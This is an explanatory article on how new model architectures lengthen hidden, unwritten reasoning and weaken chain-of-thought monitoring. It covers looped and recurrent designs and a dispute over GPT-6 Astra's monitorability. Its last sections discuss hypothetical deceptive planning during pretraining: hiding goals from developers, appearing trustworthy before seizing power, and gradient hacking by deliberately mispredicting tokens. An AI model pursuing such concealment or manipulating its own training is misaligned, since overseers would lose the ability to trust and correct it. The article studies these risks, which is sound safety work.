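The layer calculates $a_t$ and $b_t$ from the row below, so it has them for all positions before it starts computing the memory. Suppose the first token doubles the memory and adds 1, and the second triples it and adds 2. Together they turn $s$ into $3(2s+1)+2 = 6s+5$. Two numbers, 6 and 5, describe their combined effect, and two numbers are also enough for any longer stretch of tokens. The layer can therefore use the same doubling method as for the five cups. For 100,000 tokens, the sideways path has 99,999 steps, but 17 rounds of combining give the same result.

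Older recurrent networks apply a nonlinear function after every update, such as one that maps all numbers into the range from −1 to 1. Many such updates generally can't be combined into one simple formula, so a computer has to work through them in order. This made these networks slow to train on long texts.

The shortcut makes Mamba fast to train but limits what its long path can compute. Each number in its memory is only multiplied and added to, and long products and sums can both be computed in $TC^0$. Under the same precision assumptions as for transformers, a fixed number of Mamba layers can therefore solve only problems in $TC^0$. Mamba probably can't track five cups through arbitrarily many swaps either, even though its path grows with the text.

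DeltaNet, a related design, can multiply its whole memory by a matrix at each token. Slightly simplified, the update is

$$s_t = (I - \beta_t\,u_t u_t^{\top})\,s_{t-1} + b_t$$

Here $s$ is a list of numbers, $u_t$ is a vector of length one, and $\beta_t$ sets the size of the change. Suppose the memory has one number for each of the five slots. With $\beta = 2$ and $u = (1, -1, 0, 0, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, the update exchanges the first two numbers and leaves the rest unchanged, which corresponds to swapping cups 1 and 2. With exact arithmetic, one such layer could track the cups through a text of any length. Versions that keep $\beta$ at or below 1 can erase part of the memory but can't perform this swap.

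Matrices can also be combined in pairs, so DeltaNet's chain of steps can be shortened too. Sheffield and colleagues calculate that running Mamba in parallel adds depth proportional to the logarithm of the text's length, and that DeltaNet adds a power of that logarithm. They therefore count both as moderate increases in opaque serial depth, even though the software usually updates the memory one token at a time when it generates text. Such layers can solve problems outside $TC^0$, but no one expects them to evaluate deep circuits in a single pass over the text.

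Alibaba used a version of DeltaNet in most layers of Qwen3-Next in 2025. Kimi-K3 uses another version, called Kimi Delta Attention, for its running memory. Both models keep some ordinary attention layers, because a fixed-size memory can't hold every detail of a long text.

For these layers, pretraining and generation involve the same chain, because the parallel method gives the same result as the token-by-token method, apart from rounding. Training therefore uses every sideways step.

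### Feeding the top layer into the next position

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, add the longest possible arrow, from the top layer at one position to the bottom layer at the next. Instead of the plain embedding $e_t$ of the sampled token, position $t$ receives the input

$$u_t = \big(W^H h_{t-1}^{(L)}\big) \odot \sigma\big(W^G e_t\big)$$

The first part carries the previous position's final hidden state. The second part, made from the token, consists of numbers between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The token therefore controls how much of each entry in the first part reaches the new input. If two entries of the first part are 4 and −2 and the matching entries of the second are 0.5 and 0.1, the new input gets 2 and −0.2. This adds two matrix multiplications per token, less than one percent of the computation in a forward pass.

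In the addition example, position 4 could not use a sum that appeared only in $h_3^{(3)}$. With the new arrow, position 4 receives that sum before its first layer, so all three layers can process it.

Wang and colleagues point out that this doesn't increase the total depth of generation, since an ordinary model already feeds each sampled token back into its first layer. But a full-bandwidth transformer can feed back thousands of numbers instead of a single token, and no one can read them. Sheffield and colleagues therefore treat it as a model whose opaque chain of steps runs through the entire context window.

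### Replacing thousands of steps with three passes

An exact run over a training text would have to process the positions one at a time. Wang and colleagues instead run the model over the whole text several times. The first pass is an ordinary forward pass. In the second, each position receives its token combined with the top-layer state from the previous position in the first pass. The third pass does the same with the states from the second.

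Each pass handles all positions in parallel and adds one return from the top layer to the bottom. Position 1 has its exact state after the first pass, because nothing comes before it. Position 2 needs two passes, and position $t$ needs $t$. Four passes therefore reproduce the exact run over "3 + 4 =", but a text of 2,048 tokens would take 2,048 passes.

In practice, three passes are enough. In a test with a one-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens, 75 percent of batches used one pass, 22 percent used two and 3 percent used three, for an average of 1.28. Most of the extra passes came late in training, so the developers could start from an ordinary pretrained model.

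The few three-pass batches were essential for stability. A model trained with at most two passes did well at two, but its loss became unstable when Wang and colleagues ran more. With the three-pass batches added, the loss stayed flat through 30 passes, and in a further test it was similarly stable after 1,000. This stability matters because generation can send a hidden state through the loop thousands of times, and an error that grew each time would soon ruin the output.

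Gradients also flow back from each pass to the previous one, so even the top layer can learn to compute results for use at the next position. This extends pre-caching to every layer of the network.

Wang and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter models on up to 400 billion tokens. The models matched or nearly matched standard transformers trained on roughly 1.5 times as many tokens. Part of this advantage comes from the extra passes, which require more computation. In a cleaner comparison, which used the same weights with and without feedback during generation, feedback improved results on school mathematics and programming.

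The feedback also often shortened the model's written reasoning, as expected if the model kept some intermediate results in its hidden states. But Raschka, in a review of recent designs, notes that this effect disappeared after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. He adds that Wang and colleagues didn't test whether adding layers instead would have shortened the reasoning too.

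### Training every second position in turn

*Latent Recurrent Transformer* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar connection from one position to the next but trains it differently. At position $t$, the model adds a small multiple of the hidden state from one chosen layer at position $t-1$ to the input of every layer, and also mixes that hidden state into the keys and values.

Training starts with an ordinary pass over the whole text. The model then recomputes the odd positions, and after that the even ones. For the four-token example, with the top layer as the source, this goes as follows:

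1. The first pass fills in all four columns of the grid.
2. The model recomputes positions 1 and 3. Position 3 now receives the first-pass result from position 2.
3. The model recomputes positions 2 and 4. Position 4 receives the new result from position 3.

The prediction at position 4 then depends on a chain through three columns, or nine layers, while the chain for position 3 has only six layers. The model computes each position twice, so training takes about as much compute as two passes, but every even position from position 4 on gets the depth of three passes.

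Huang and colleagues tested models with 1.3 and 2.1 billion parameters and repeated each run three times. To account for the extra computation in their design, they compared it with standard transformers trained on twice as many tokens. Their design still had a lower loss and better average scores on 22 tasks, so the gain doesn't come merely from more computation. Generating text took 9 percent longer than with a standard transformer.

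Another variant cuts each text into chunks and passes a result only from the end of one chunk to the start of the next. This needs just one computation per token, but it worked less well. Most positions never receive a result from the position right before them, so the model has little chance to learn how to use one.

### How much of the chain training covers

The smaller of Huang and colleagues' models has 20 layers and trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens. For a model of that size, the longest chains through hidden states are:

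| Design | In pretraining | When generating 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard transformer** | 20 | 20 |
| **Linear recurrence in every layer** | 2,067 | 2,067 |
| **Full-bandwidth transformer** | 20, 40 or 60, depending on the batch | 40,960 |
| **Latent Recurrent Transformer, fed from the top layer** | 60 | 40,960 |
| **All layers run twice** | 40 | 40 |

In the full-bandwidth and Latent Recurrent designs, pretraining exercises at most 60 of the 40,960 steps that generation allows, or about 0.15 percent. In the full-bandwidth transformer, three quarters of the batches exercise no more steps than training a standard model would. Training on more documents doesn't change this, because each document gets the same small number of passes.

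The chain in a full-bandwidth transformer also doesn't grow with the length of the prompt, only with the text the model writes after it. The standard method reads the prompt in a single ordinary pass, and a variant uses two passes for better results. To prepare the model for the switch from plain tokens to combined inputs, the training texts make that switch at a random point.

Even when a design permits a long chain of steps, the trained model may not make much use of it. Wang and colleagues found that after three passes, further passes barely changed the hidden states or the loss. Since enough passes reproduce the exact token-by-token run, that run must give nearly the same hidden states on ordinary text as three passes do. In a 20-layer model, three passes contain chains of only 60 steps. The architecture permits tens of thousands of steps, but the trained model seems to gain almost nothing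 from chains much longer than 60.

This may result from the training method, since training with only two returns doesn't encourage a model to learn a calculation that needs two hundred. It may also reflect the texts, since such long calculations don't help predict most of them. A small difference in the hidden states could still matter on a task with a long chain of exact steps. Further training on generated solutions, in which the model runs the loop thousands of times, might teach it to use more of the chain.

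### Taking keys and values from the top layer

A position can also reach finished results through attention. A layer-condensed cache holds a single set of keys and values, made from the top layer, and all the layers read that set:

$$k_i = W_K\,h_i^{(L)}, \qquad v_i = W_V\,h_i^{(L)}$$

In the small grid, position 4 can then read $h_1^{(3)}$, $h_2^{(3)}$ and $h_3^{(3)}$ in its first layer. It can't read its own top layer, which hasn't been computed yet, so attention covers only the positions before it.

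The main appeal of this design is that it saves memory. The cache for the small grid shrinks from twelve key-value pairs to four, and a model with 61 layers would need only 1/61 of the usual cache. The longer chain is a side effect. The design also gives each position direct access to every finished result earlier in the text, so a conclusion from page one doesn't have to pass through all the positions in between, as it would if each position were connected only to the previous one.

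A milder version lets each layer compute its keys and values from its own output instead of its input. Position 4 can then read $h_3^{(2)}$ in layer 2. This links each position to later ones within the same layer and makes the longest chain $L+T-1$. Mamba's chain is just as long, but each step here includes attention weights and a feed-forward computation, and no short formula can combine such steps. The longer path could therefore do more here than in a linear recurrence.

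Parallel training again requires repeated passes. The first pass uses stand-in keys and values, and each later pass uses those computed in the previous one. When the keys and values come from the top layer, the chain in pretraining can have at most $kL$ layer steps after $k$ passes, however long the text is.

### Updating the weights while reading

Test-time training lets information from upper layers reach lower ones without adding a connection between hidden states. The model reads a stretch of text, calculates its loss there, and uses the gradient to update its weights before it reads on. The loss depends on the top layer's output, and the update changes layers further down, so the lower layers process the next stretch with weights that already hold some information from the top layer's earlier results.

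With an update after every 1,000 tokens, a text of 100,000 tokens would allow 99 updates before the last 1,000 tokens. Each update would add a forward pass and a backward pass through the layers to the chain, so the chain would grow with the text, but only once every 1,000 tokens.

How much this matters for reasoning depends on what the updates have learned to store. Sheffield and colleagues distinguish two versions. In the simpler one, the updates are ordinary training steps that make the model better at predicting the text. In the other, an outer round of training adjusts the model so that its updates are as useful as possible for the tokens that follow. This requires passing the gradient back through many successive updates.

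The second version is an exception to the pattern in the table above. Training applies its updates in order, so the chain grows during training as well as during use. Sheffield and colleagues think a scaled-up model of this type could become about as hard to oversee as one that occasionally passes hidden states back to its first layer.

### Running the same layers several times

A looped transformer uses its layers more than once before it predicts the next token. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model released in July 2026, has 22 layers. According to Raschka, the hidden states go through the full stack twice, for 44 layer steps.

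If we loop through the three layers of the small grid twice, the grid has six rows. Every arrow still goes either straight up or up and to the right, so the chain has six steps whether the text has four tokens or a million. Looping makes the grid taller, but it doesn't connect a high row to a lower one at a later position.

Training therefore stays parallel across the text. The computer fills in the six rows one after another, and the gradient flows back through both uses of each layer. Pretraining already runs all $2L$ steps, so generation adds none.

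The design mainly saves memory for weights. Every token still goes through 44 layer steps, so it requires as much computation as a model with 44 different layers. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* that studies have found looped models need 50 to 90 percent less computing power for the same performance. Such figures depend heavily on how the models are compared. Raschka reports on a study, SMELT, that compared looped and ordinary models with about the same computation per token, number of weights and cache size. There, looping reduced the training compute needed to reach a given loss by 6.8 to 18 percent.

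The number of loops varies widely. Nanbeige's developers found that a third loop helped only a little and made training slower and less stable. Ouro, a model from ByteDance, runs 48 layers four times, for 192 layer steps. Huginn, a research model with 3.5 billion parameters, has two layers at the start, four in a loop and two at the end. With 64 loops, a token goes through $2 + 64 \times 4 + 2 = 260$ layer steps.

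Huginn's developers varied the number of loops at random during training, so users can choose the number when they run the model. More loops help most on tasks with several steps. Results on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, level off after about eight loops, whereas mathematics and programming benefit from more. Another study that Raschka describes found that looping improves a model's multi-step mathematics but doesn't let it memorise more facts. Both results fit the idea that loops add steps of computation rather than knowledge.

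### When loops share a cache

Normally, the second loop has its own cache of keys and values, so Nanbeige needs as much cache as an ordinary model with 44 layers. Sharing keys and values between loops saves memory. It can also create a path that looping alone lacks, from the second loop at one position to the first loop at later positions.

Huginn's developers describe a scheme with a fixed number of cache slots. Suppose there are ten loops and five slots. Loops 1 to 5 fill the slots, and loops 6 to 10 overwrite them in the same order. When the model processes the next token, its first loop reads slot 1, which holds the sixth loop's result from the previous position. The model can carry that result through five more loops and write the outcome to slot 1 for the token after.

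Each new token can therefore lengthen the chain by up to five loops. With four layers per loop, 1,000 generated tokens would allow about 20,000 layer steps, although no single token goes through more than ten loops. The generated tokens could all be dots, because later positions get earlier results from the cache.

The chain grows with the length of the text only when an early loop reads something that a later loop wrote at an earlier position. If the second loop only reuses keys and values from the first, all arrows still lead from lower rows to higher ones, and the chain doesn't grow.

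The long chain appears only when the model processes tokens one after another, as it does when it generates text. When it reads a prompt in one parallel pass, all positions go through loop 1 at the same time. No position has reached loop 6 yet, so the slots contain no later results to read. A model trained in parallel therefore never uses the long chain as it learns, and Huginn's developers present cache sharing as something the finished model can do without special training. Sharing works well enough there to save memory, but this doesn't show whether a model can carry a long calculation along a path it never used in training.

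### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Outsiders still disagree about which of these designs, if any, OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra. The public debate began with the report on which The Information based *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026), a broadcast about the model's looping architecture. A day later, Kahn wrote that OpenAI uses recurrent depth in part of the model and described a loop through a block of several layers. Such a loop would give Astra more sequential steps at each position, but the chain of steps would not grow with the length of the text.

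Many critics worried less about Astra itself than about what might follow. A company can add loops to a looped model much more easily than it can add layers to an ordinary one. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, told OpenAI that others might go further even if OpenAI doesn't.

Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's current frontier models is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He agreed that monitoring written reasoning was becoming harder, but attributed this to "reasons not contingent on architecture changes". He said OpenAI would share more about Astra's architecture later.

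The statement rules out a loop that repeats the whole network dozens of times, but it doesn't confirm that Astra uses a loop at all. Raschka points out that Astra could equally have twice as many ordinary layers. He considers looping highly likely, though he thinks better training methods and data explain most of Astra's performance. A factor of two is not negligible, since depth takes three to four years to double at the rate Sheffield and colleagues estimate for ordinary transformers.

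The developer of LatentMathBench, the test with long lists of small calculations, made the more basic objection that Pachocki didn't say whether he meant depth per token or over a whole generated text. If he meant per token, a model with few loops and a shared cache could fit his statement and still have an opaque chain of steps that grows with every token. The developer suspected something like this because of Astra's large lead on the benchmark.

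Someone replied that other statements from OpenAI indicate no recurrence at all, and that those statements would border on lies if Astra used a shared cache. The benchmark is also weak evidence for cache sharing, because its calculations are all in the prompt. If Astra reads the prompt in one parallel pass, a shared cache does not lengthen its chain of steps there. If the server instead reads a long prompt in several pieces, later pieces could use the finished results of earlier ones, but that would add only one return per piece. Better shortcuts or a moderate increase in depth seem at least as likely to explain the lead.

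By October, Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* was treating recurrent depth in Astra as established. It quotes OpenAI's statement in its documentation that Astra shows a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models. It also reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, including Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, who had argued internally for keeping models' reasoning readable. Korbak believes he lost his job because of this, but OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information.

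OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (2026) examines what makes written reasoning harder to monitor. It reports that models are better at reasoning without writing it out when their base model predicts text better, and after "some architectural changes". Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes in its chain of thought. The researchers expect monitoring to become harder as models become more capable.

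This gives architecture a larger role than Pachocki's September reply suggested, though it is compatible with his view that monitoring would decline even without a change in architecture. It also fits Sheffield and colleagues' view that greater depth is a plausible major cause of Astra's lower monitorability. But an architectural change that improves unwritten reasoning could be a loop, a taller stack of ordinary layers, or a connection from high layers to later positions, and only the last would let the chain of steps grow with the text.

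## Whether a model can build up long reasoning while reading during pretraining

In a standard transformer, no connection leads from a higher layer to a lower layer at a later position, so the number of layers limits how many serial steps of reasoning a model can do while reading a document in pretraining. For example, a model with 80 layers would process a detective novel of 100,000 tokens in one forward pass if the novel fit in its context window.

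### Ten handovers in a detective novel

Early in the novel, a train ticket shows that the butler was in London on the night of the murder. If an 80-layer model reaches this conclusion in layer 60 at the ticket's position, later positions can read it only from layer 61 onward, so any reasoning that builds on it has 20 layers left.

The model can build a longer chain of conclusions if it completes the first one in an earlier layer. Suppose each handover, in which a position reads an earlier result and derives a new one, takes eight layers. The first conclusion is then complete in layer 8, the second in layer 16 and the tenth in layer 80, the last layer, where no other position can read it. The model can't draw an eleventh conclusion that depends on the tenth, however much of the novel is still to come. This is true whether the ten handovers happen within a paragraph or lie 10,000 tokens apart.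 Eight layers is only an assumption. With four layers per handover, the chain could reach twenty conclusions.

The limit applies only to chains of conclusions in which each depends on the one before. The model can follow thousands of other clues at the same time. When it can combine steps in pairs, as with the swaps of cups, ten rounds of eight layers are enough for 1,024 steps.

When the same model writes a novel of 100,000 tokens, it computes 8 million hidden states, as many as when it reads one of that length. But each token it samples is fed back into the first layer, so the chain leading to the last token can have 8 million layer steps instead of 80, which is enough for a million handovers of eight layers each.

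Few documents are as long as a novel. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that half of the documents in the web text for K2-V2, an open language model, have no more than 330 words. The public-domain books in its training data average 69,000 words, roughly the length of the novel in the example. But the limit of 80 layer steps is the same for the web documents and the books.

### When the text states its own conclusions

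Detective novels usually state intermediate conclusions in the text. If the inspector says in chapter 12 that the butler was in London, that conclusion enters the network again as ordinary tokens, and every position after that sentence can use all 80 layers to build on it. If a novel states each conclusion, the model can therefore follow a hundred of them without ever having to make more than a few inferences in a row.

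But the author chose those conclusions, and because of teacher forcing, the model gets the inspector's words as input whatever it had worked out itself. If its hidden states in layer 70 pointed to the gardener, and no character ever mentions this possibility, the idea never re-enters the network at the first layer. The text therefore extends the model's reasoning only when that reasoning follows the author's and the author wrote down the steps.

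Writers often leave out steps in their reasoning. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (Wang, Yang et al., 2025) gives the example of a mathematical text in which the next token is "890", a number that follows from several steps of dividing polynomials and finding divisors. One question with this answer is to find the largest whole number $n$ for which $n^3 + 100$ is divisible by $n + 10$. Dividing $n^3 + 100$ by $n + 10$ leaves a remainder of −900, so $n + 10$ has to divide 900, and the largest such $n$ is 890. A model that can't fit these steps into its layers can only memorise the number, which won't help it with a different problem.

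Wang and colleagues therefore had an existing AI model write an explanation of each document, as if an expert were thinking it through, and added it to the end of the document. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, one with these explanations and one without. The explanations raised accuracy on GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths problems, from 19.2 to 50.1 percent, although the model trained with them had seen only about a third as many original documents.

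The model probably learned from the explanations how to write such reasoning itself, and the maths tests allowed it to do so. Its improvement therefore doesn't mean that it can reason for longer while it reads. The explanation also comes after the document, so the model can't use it to predict "890" within the document.

The missing steps can also be written into the text, where later positions can use them. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) describes a training stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which a stronger model inserts its thoughts throughout a document. In the novel, it might add a note after the train ticket that the butler was in London. Every later position could then use this conclusion from its first layer. The chain of reasoning can be as long as the stronger model made it, and the model in training can still read the whole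 document in one parallel pass. But the stronger model did the sequential work beforehand and decided which thoughts to write down.

AI-written text may contain little reasoning. The data for K2-V2 include about 950 billion words of web pages followed by questions and answers that another model wrote. According to *K2-V2*, the better questions are about details, such as prices or dimensions, that a reader can find in a single sentence or short passage.

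Reading worked-out reasoning also doesn't guarantee that a model can use the method without writing out the steps. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) trained a small transformer to determine whether a string of 50 bits contains an odd number of ones, using some texts that showed the steps and others that gave only the answer. Accuracy stayed at about 50 percent, no better than guessing, throughout pretraining. It rose as soon as reinforcement learning began to reward the model's own attempts for correct answers, and the model's outputs became longer. A transformer can in principle solve this task by counting in a single layer, so the failure reflects how hard the task was to learn, not a limit on what the layers could compute.

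### What weight updates carry from one document to the next

Pretraining does contain a very long sequence of dependent steps, because each weight update starts from the weights that the last one produced. Wang and colleagues trained their models with 25,000 updates. In the 80-layer model, each update would involve a forward and a backward pass through all 80 layers, so the whole run would form a chain of 4 million layer steps, half as long as the chain for writing the novel.

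However, this chain of updates doesn't carry a train of thought. Each of those updates pooled the losses from 4 million tokens, as many as in 40 novels. The model's suspicion of the gardener can reach the next batch of documents only through the update, and it affects the update only if it changes the predicted probabilities of tokens in the text.

The updates do carry knowledge and skill forward. If many documents state a conclusion that the model first needed 60 layers to derive, training can store it in the weights so that the model recalls it in a few layers and has more left to reason from it. Over thousands of updates, training can build one ability on another, but each ability has to improve the prediction of actual text. Balesni and colleagues also found that a model may fail to combine facts it learned from separate documents unless it writes out its reasoning.

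Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider memory especially hard to oversee when a model stores vectors that people can't read and keeps them from one query to the next. The model could repeatedly read an entry, process it further and write the result back, so neither the number of layers nor the length of the text would limit how much hidden sequential work goes into an entry. Weights also last from one document to the next and are hard to read. But in pretraining the optimiser writes to them, following the gradient of the loss, and the model has no operation for saving a half-finished plan.

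### Pretraining methods in which the model writes

All of this assumes that the model only reads during pretraining. Since 2024, researchers have tried several methods in which the model also generates tokens, which allows longer chains of serial computation.

In *Quiet-STaR*, Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) continued pretraining Mistral 7B on web text. After every token of a document, the model generates a short thought and then predicts how the text continues. Training makes a thought more likely if it improved the prediction more than other thoughts sampled at the same position. The model's accuracy rose from 5.9 to 10.9 percent on GSM8K and from 36.3 to 47.2 percent on a test of common sense, without fine-tuning on either.

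To limit the compute this takes, the model generates the thoughts for all positions in parallel. When generating a thought, it can attend to the document up to that position and to the thought's earlier tokens, but not to the thoughts at other positions. With thoughts of 16 tokens, an 80-layer model could perform 17 passes in a row before a prediction, or 1,360 layer steps. If the thought generated at the train ticket includes the conclusion that the butler was in London, the model can't use that thought when generating thoughts in the next chapter and has to start again from the text.

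The chain would grow with the document if all the thoughts stayed readable. But for the novel, the model would have to generate 1.6 million thought tokens one after another, so training would lose the speed of parallel reading.

*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) allows much longer thoughts. The model writes eight chains of thought for the same stretch of text, each ending in a prediction that earns a reward of 1 if it matches the actual continuation and 0 otherwise. Although the method is called pre-training, Dong and colleagues started with a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason in writing. They trained it on hard-to-predict tokens in solutions to competition maths problems. On the hardest tokens, the trained model was right 23.8 percent of the time. The original model was right 20.4 percent of the time without reasoning, and only 1.4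 percent of the time when it tried to reason before predicting.

*RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward that doesn't require an exact match. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the model gives the actual next token after a thought, divided by the probability a slowly updated copy of the model gives it without one. If the thought raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward is the logarithm of 2, or 0.69. The method could work at every token, but in their experiments the researchers applied it to one random token per document, so a model reading the novel would stop to think once in 100,000 tokens.

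Tan and colleagues also train models on longer continuations. They split documents into chunks of 128 tokens and have the model write its own version of the next chunk. A stronger model judges these attempts against the original chunk and a rewritten one, and the model in training learns from the preferred version. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model this way, both from an existing checkpoint and from scratch. Early in training, the model's own attempts are poor, so it learns mostly from the original and rewritten text.

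The table shows how long the chains could be if these methods were used with an 80-layer model:

| What the model does | Tokens it writes in a row | Longest chain in layer steps | Can the chain continue through the document? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reads a document** | 0 | 80 | No |
| **Quiet-STaR, with thoughts of 16 tokens** | 16 | 1,360 | No |
| **Writes the next chunk** | 128 | 10,240 | No |
| **Reinforcement Pre-Training** | Up to about 8,000 | Up to about 640,000 | No |
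| **Writes a whole novel** | 100,000 | 8,000,000 | Yes |

In each of the three pretraining methods, the model returns to the original document after it has made its prediction or written its chunk. It can generate long reasoning at one place in the text, but it doesn't carry that reasoning over to the next.

The chains in the table run through tokens that people could read, so they don't add to opaque serial depth. But Quiet-STaR rewards a thought for improving predictions, whether or not it makes sense to a person.

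Useful written reasoning can start early in pretraining. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) rewarded checkpoints from a 50-billion-token run for correct final answers to maths problems. The model learned from solutions it had written itself. For a one-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2 to 18 percent at the checkpoint after 4 billion tokens. Some attempts with checkpoints from before 10 billion tokens failed, and the 18 percent figure comes only from successful runs.

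*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) starts with two untrained transformers. From the beginning of training, one writes short computer programs and the other learns to predict the bytes they output. The first model gets a higher reward for programs that extend what the second has recently been learning. The predicting model still reads its data in one parallel pass. A program may run many loops before it finishes, but this sequential work happens outside both networks, just as an author's reasoning happens before a model reads the book.

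### Could a model plan before it generates text?

These limits matter to a debate in AI safety about whether a model could make harmful plans during pretraining, before anyone has sampled from it. For example, a model might come to pursue its own goals and work out that it should hide them from its developers.

One reason for doubt is that a forward pass has limited depth. In *Goal oriented cognition in “a single forward pass”*, the forum writers habryka and dxu discuss how much goal-directed thinking one pass can contain. habryka argues that most kinds of search are recurrent, and that transformers don't seem to be recurrent in the relevant way. habryka can easily imagine a general search taking place over a whole generated text, but not within a single pass.

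Brown-Cohen and colleagues support this view with a result from complexity theory. In 1987, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis studied the problem of planning a series of actions with partly random outcomes. Under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits can't solve this problem in general. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one pass.

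A participant in another forum discussion compared deception with arithmetic. A single pass can't multiply numbers of arbitrary length, although correct products would directly improve the model's predictions. A plan to appear trustworthy now and seize power later would improve predictions far less directly, so training is less likely to produce it. The participant suspected that people see a finished model plan over many passes and wrongly assume that each pass can do the same.

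The model also has no means of acting on a plan. In standard pretraining, software uses its output probabilities to calculate the loss and doesn't turn them into messages or commands. The probabilities do affect the next weight update, so a model could in theory influence its own training by predicting some tokens badly on purpose, an idea known as gradient hacking. But bad predictions raise the loss, and training tends to change the weights that cause them. One forum commenter had the impression that almost everyone who trains leading models considers such behaviour unlikely, if they think about it at all.

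Others reply that harmful reasoning can be short. A participant in the discussion about arithmetic counted about six steps in the deceptive plan above, and argued that models already seem to follow this kind of reasoning when they predict the transcript of a conversation in which one person deceives another. Another participant added that a large network can do an enormous amount of work in parallel if the reasoning is fairly shallow.

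At eight layers per step, six steps would take 48 of the 80 layers. Limited depth therefore makes elaborate plans unlikely but doesn't rule out a simple deceptive thought. Subramani's tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest that six steps would still be hard, though more familiar steps might take fewer layers.

A model might also learn the results of planning without doing the planning in one pass. dxu points to AlphaZero, a program that plays board games. Its network proposes the next move in a single pass, but it learned to imitate the results of a search through many possible continuations. dxu therefore expects the network's computation to take into account moves beyond the next one. habryka replies that this look-ahead still has to fit into one pass, and dxu accepts that the network alone would eventually stop improving, even though adding a search would still help.

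*Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) similarly moves written reasoning into the weights. Training starts with written thoughts and proceeds in stages until the model is back to predicting the next token directly.

In both cases, a longer process did the sequential work before the network learned to imitate its results. Human authors do that work for ordinary documents. A model could learn a deceptive strategy from stories or histories and recall it in a few layers, if this helps it predict similar texts. Adapting the strategy to its own situation would take further steps, and the limit on depth applies to those steps.

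Another argument, from a commenter, is that a plan doesn't have to fit into one pass, because each pass only has to work out the next action. This is plausible when a model generates text, since the text can carry the plan from one pass to the next. In pretraining, though, passes over different documents share only the weights. The commenter also noted that, for a model still in testing, the next action in almost any plan would be to predict the text well and use no layers for longer-term goals.

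Abilities learned in pretraining could become more dangerous once the model starts to write. habryka suspects that, after little further training, a network could use its methods for pursuing goals within one prediction to pursue goals across a whole text, but is unsure how well they would transfer. Pretraining methods that include generated tokens would make the model start writing earlier. The training-time incidents reported in 2026 involved models that were generating text and using tools.
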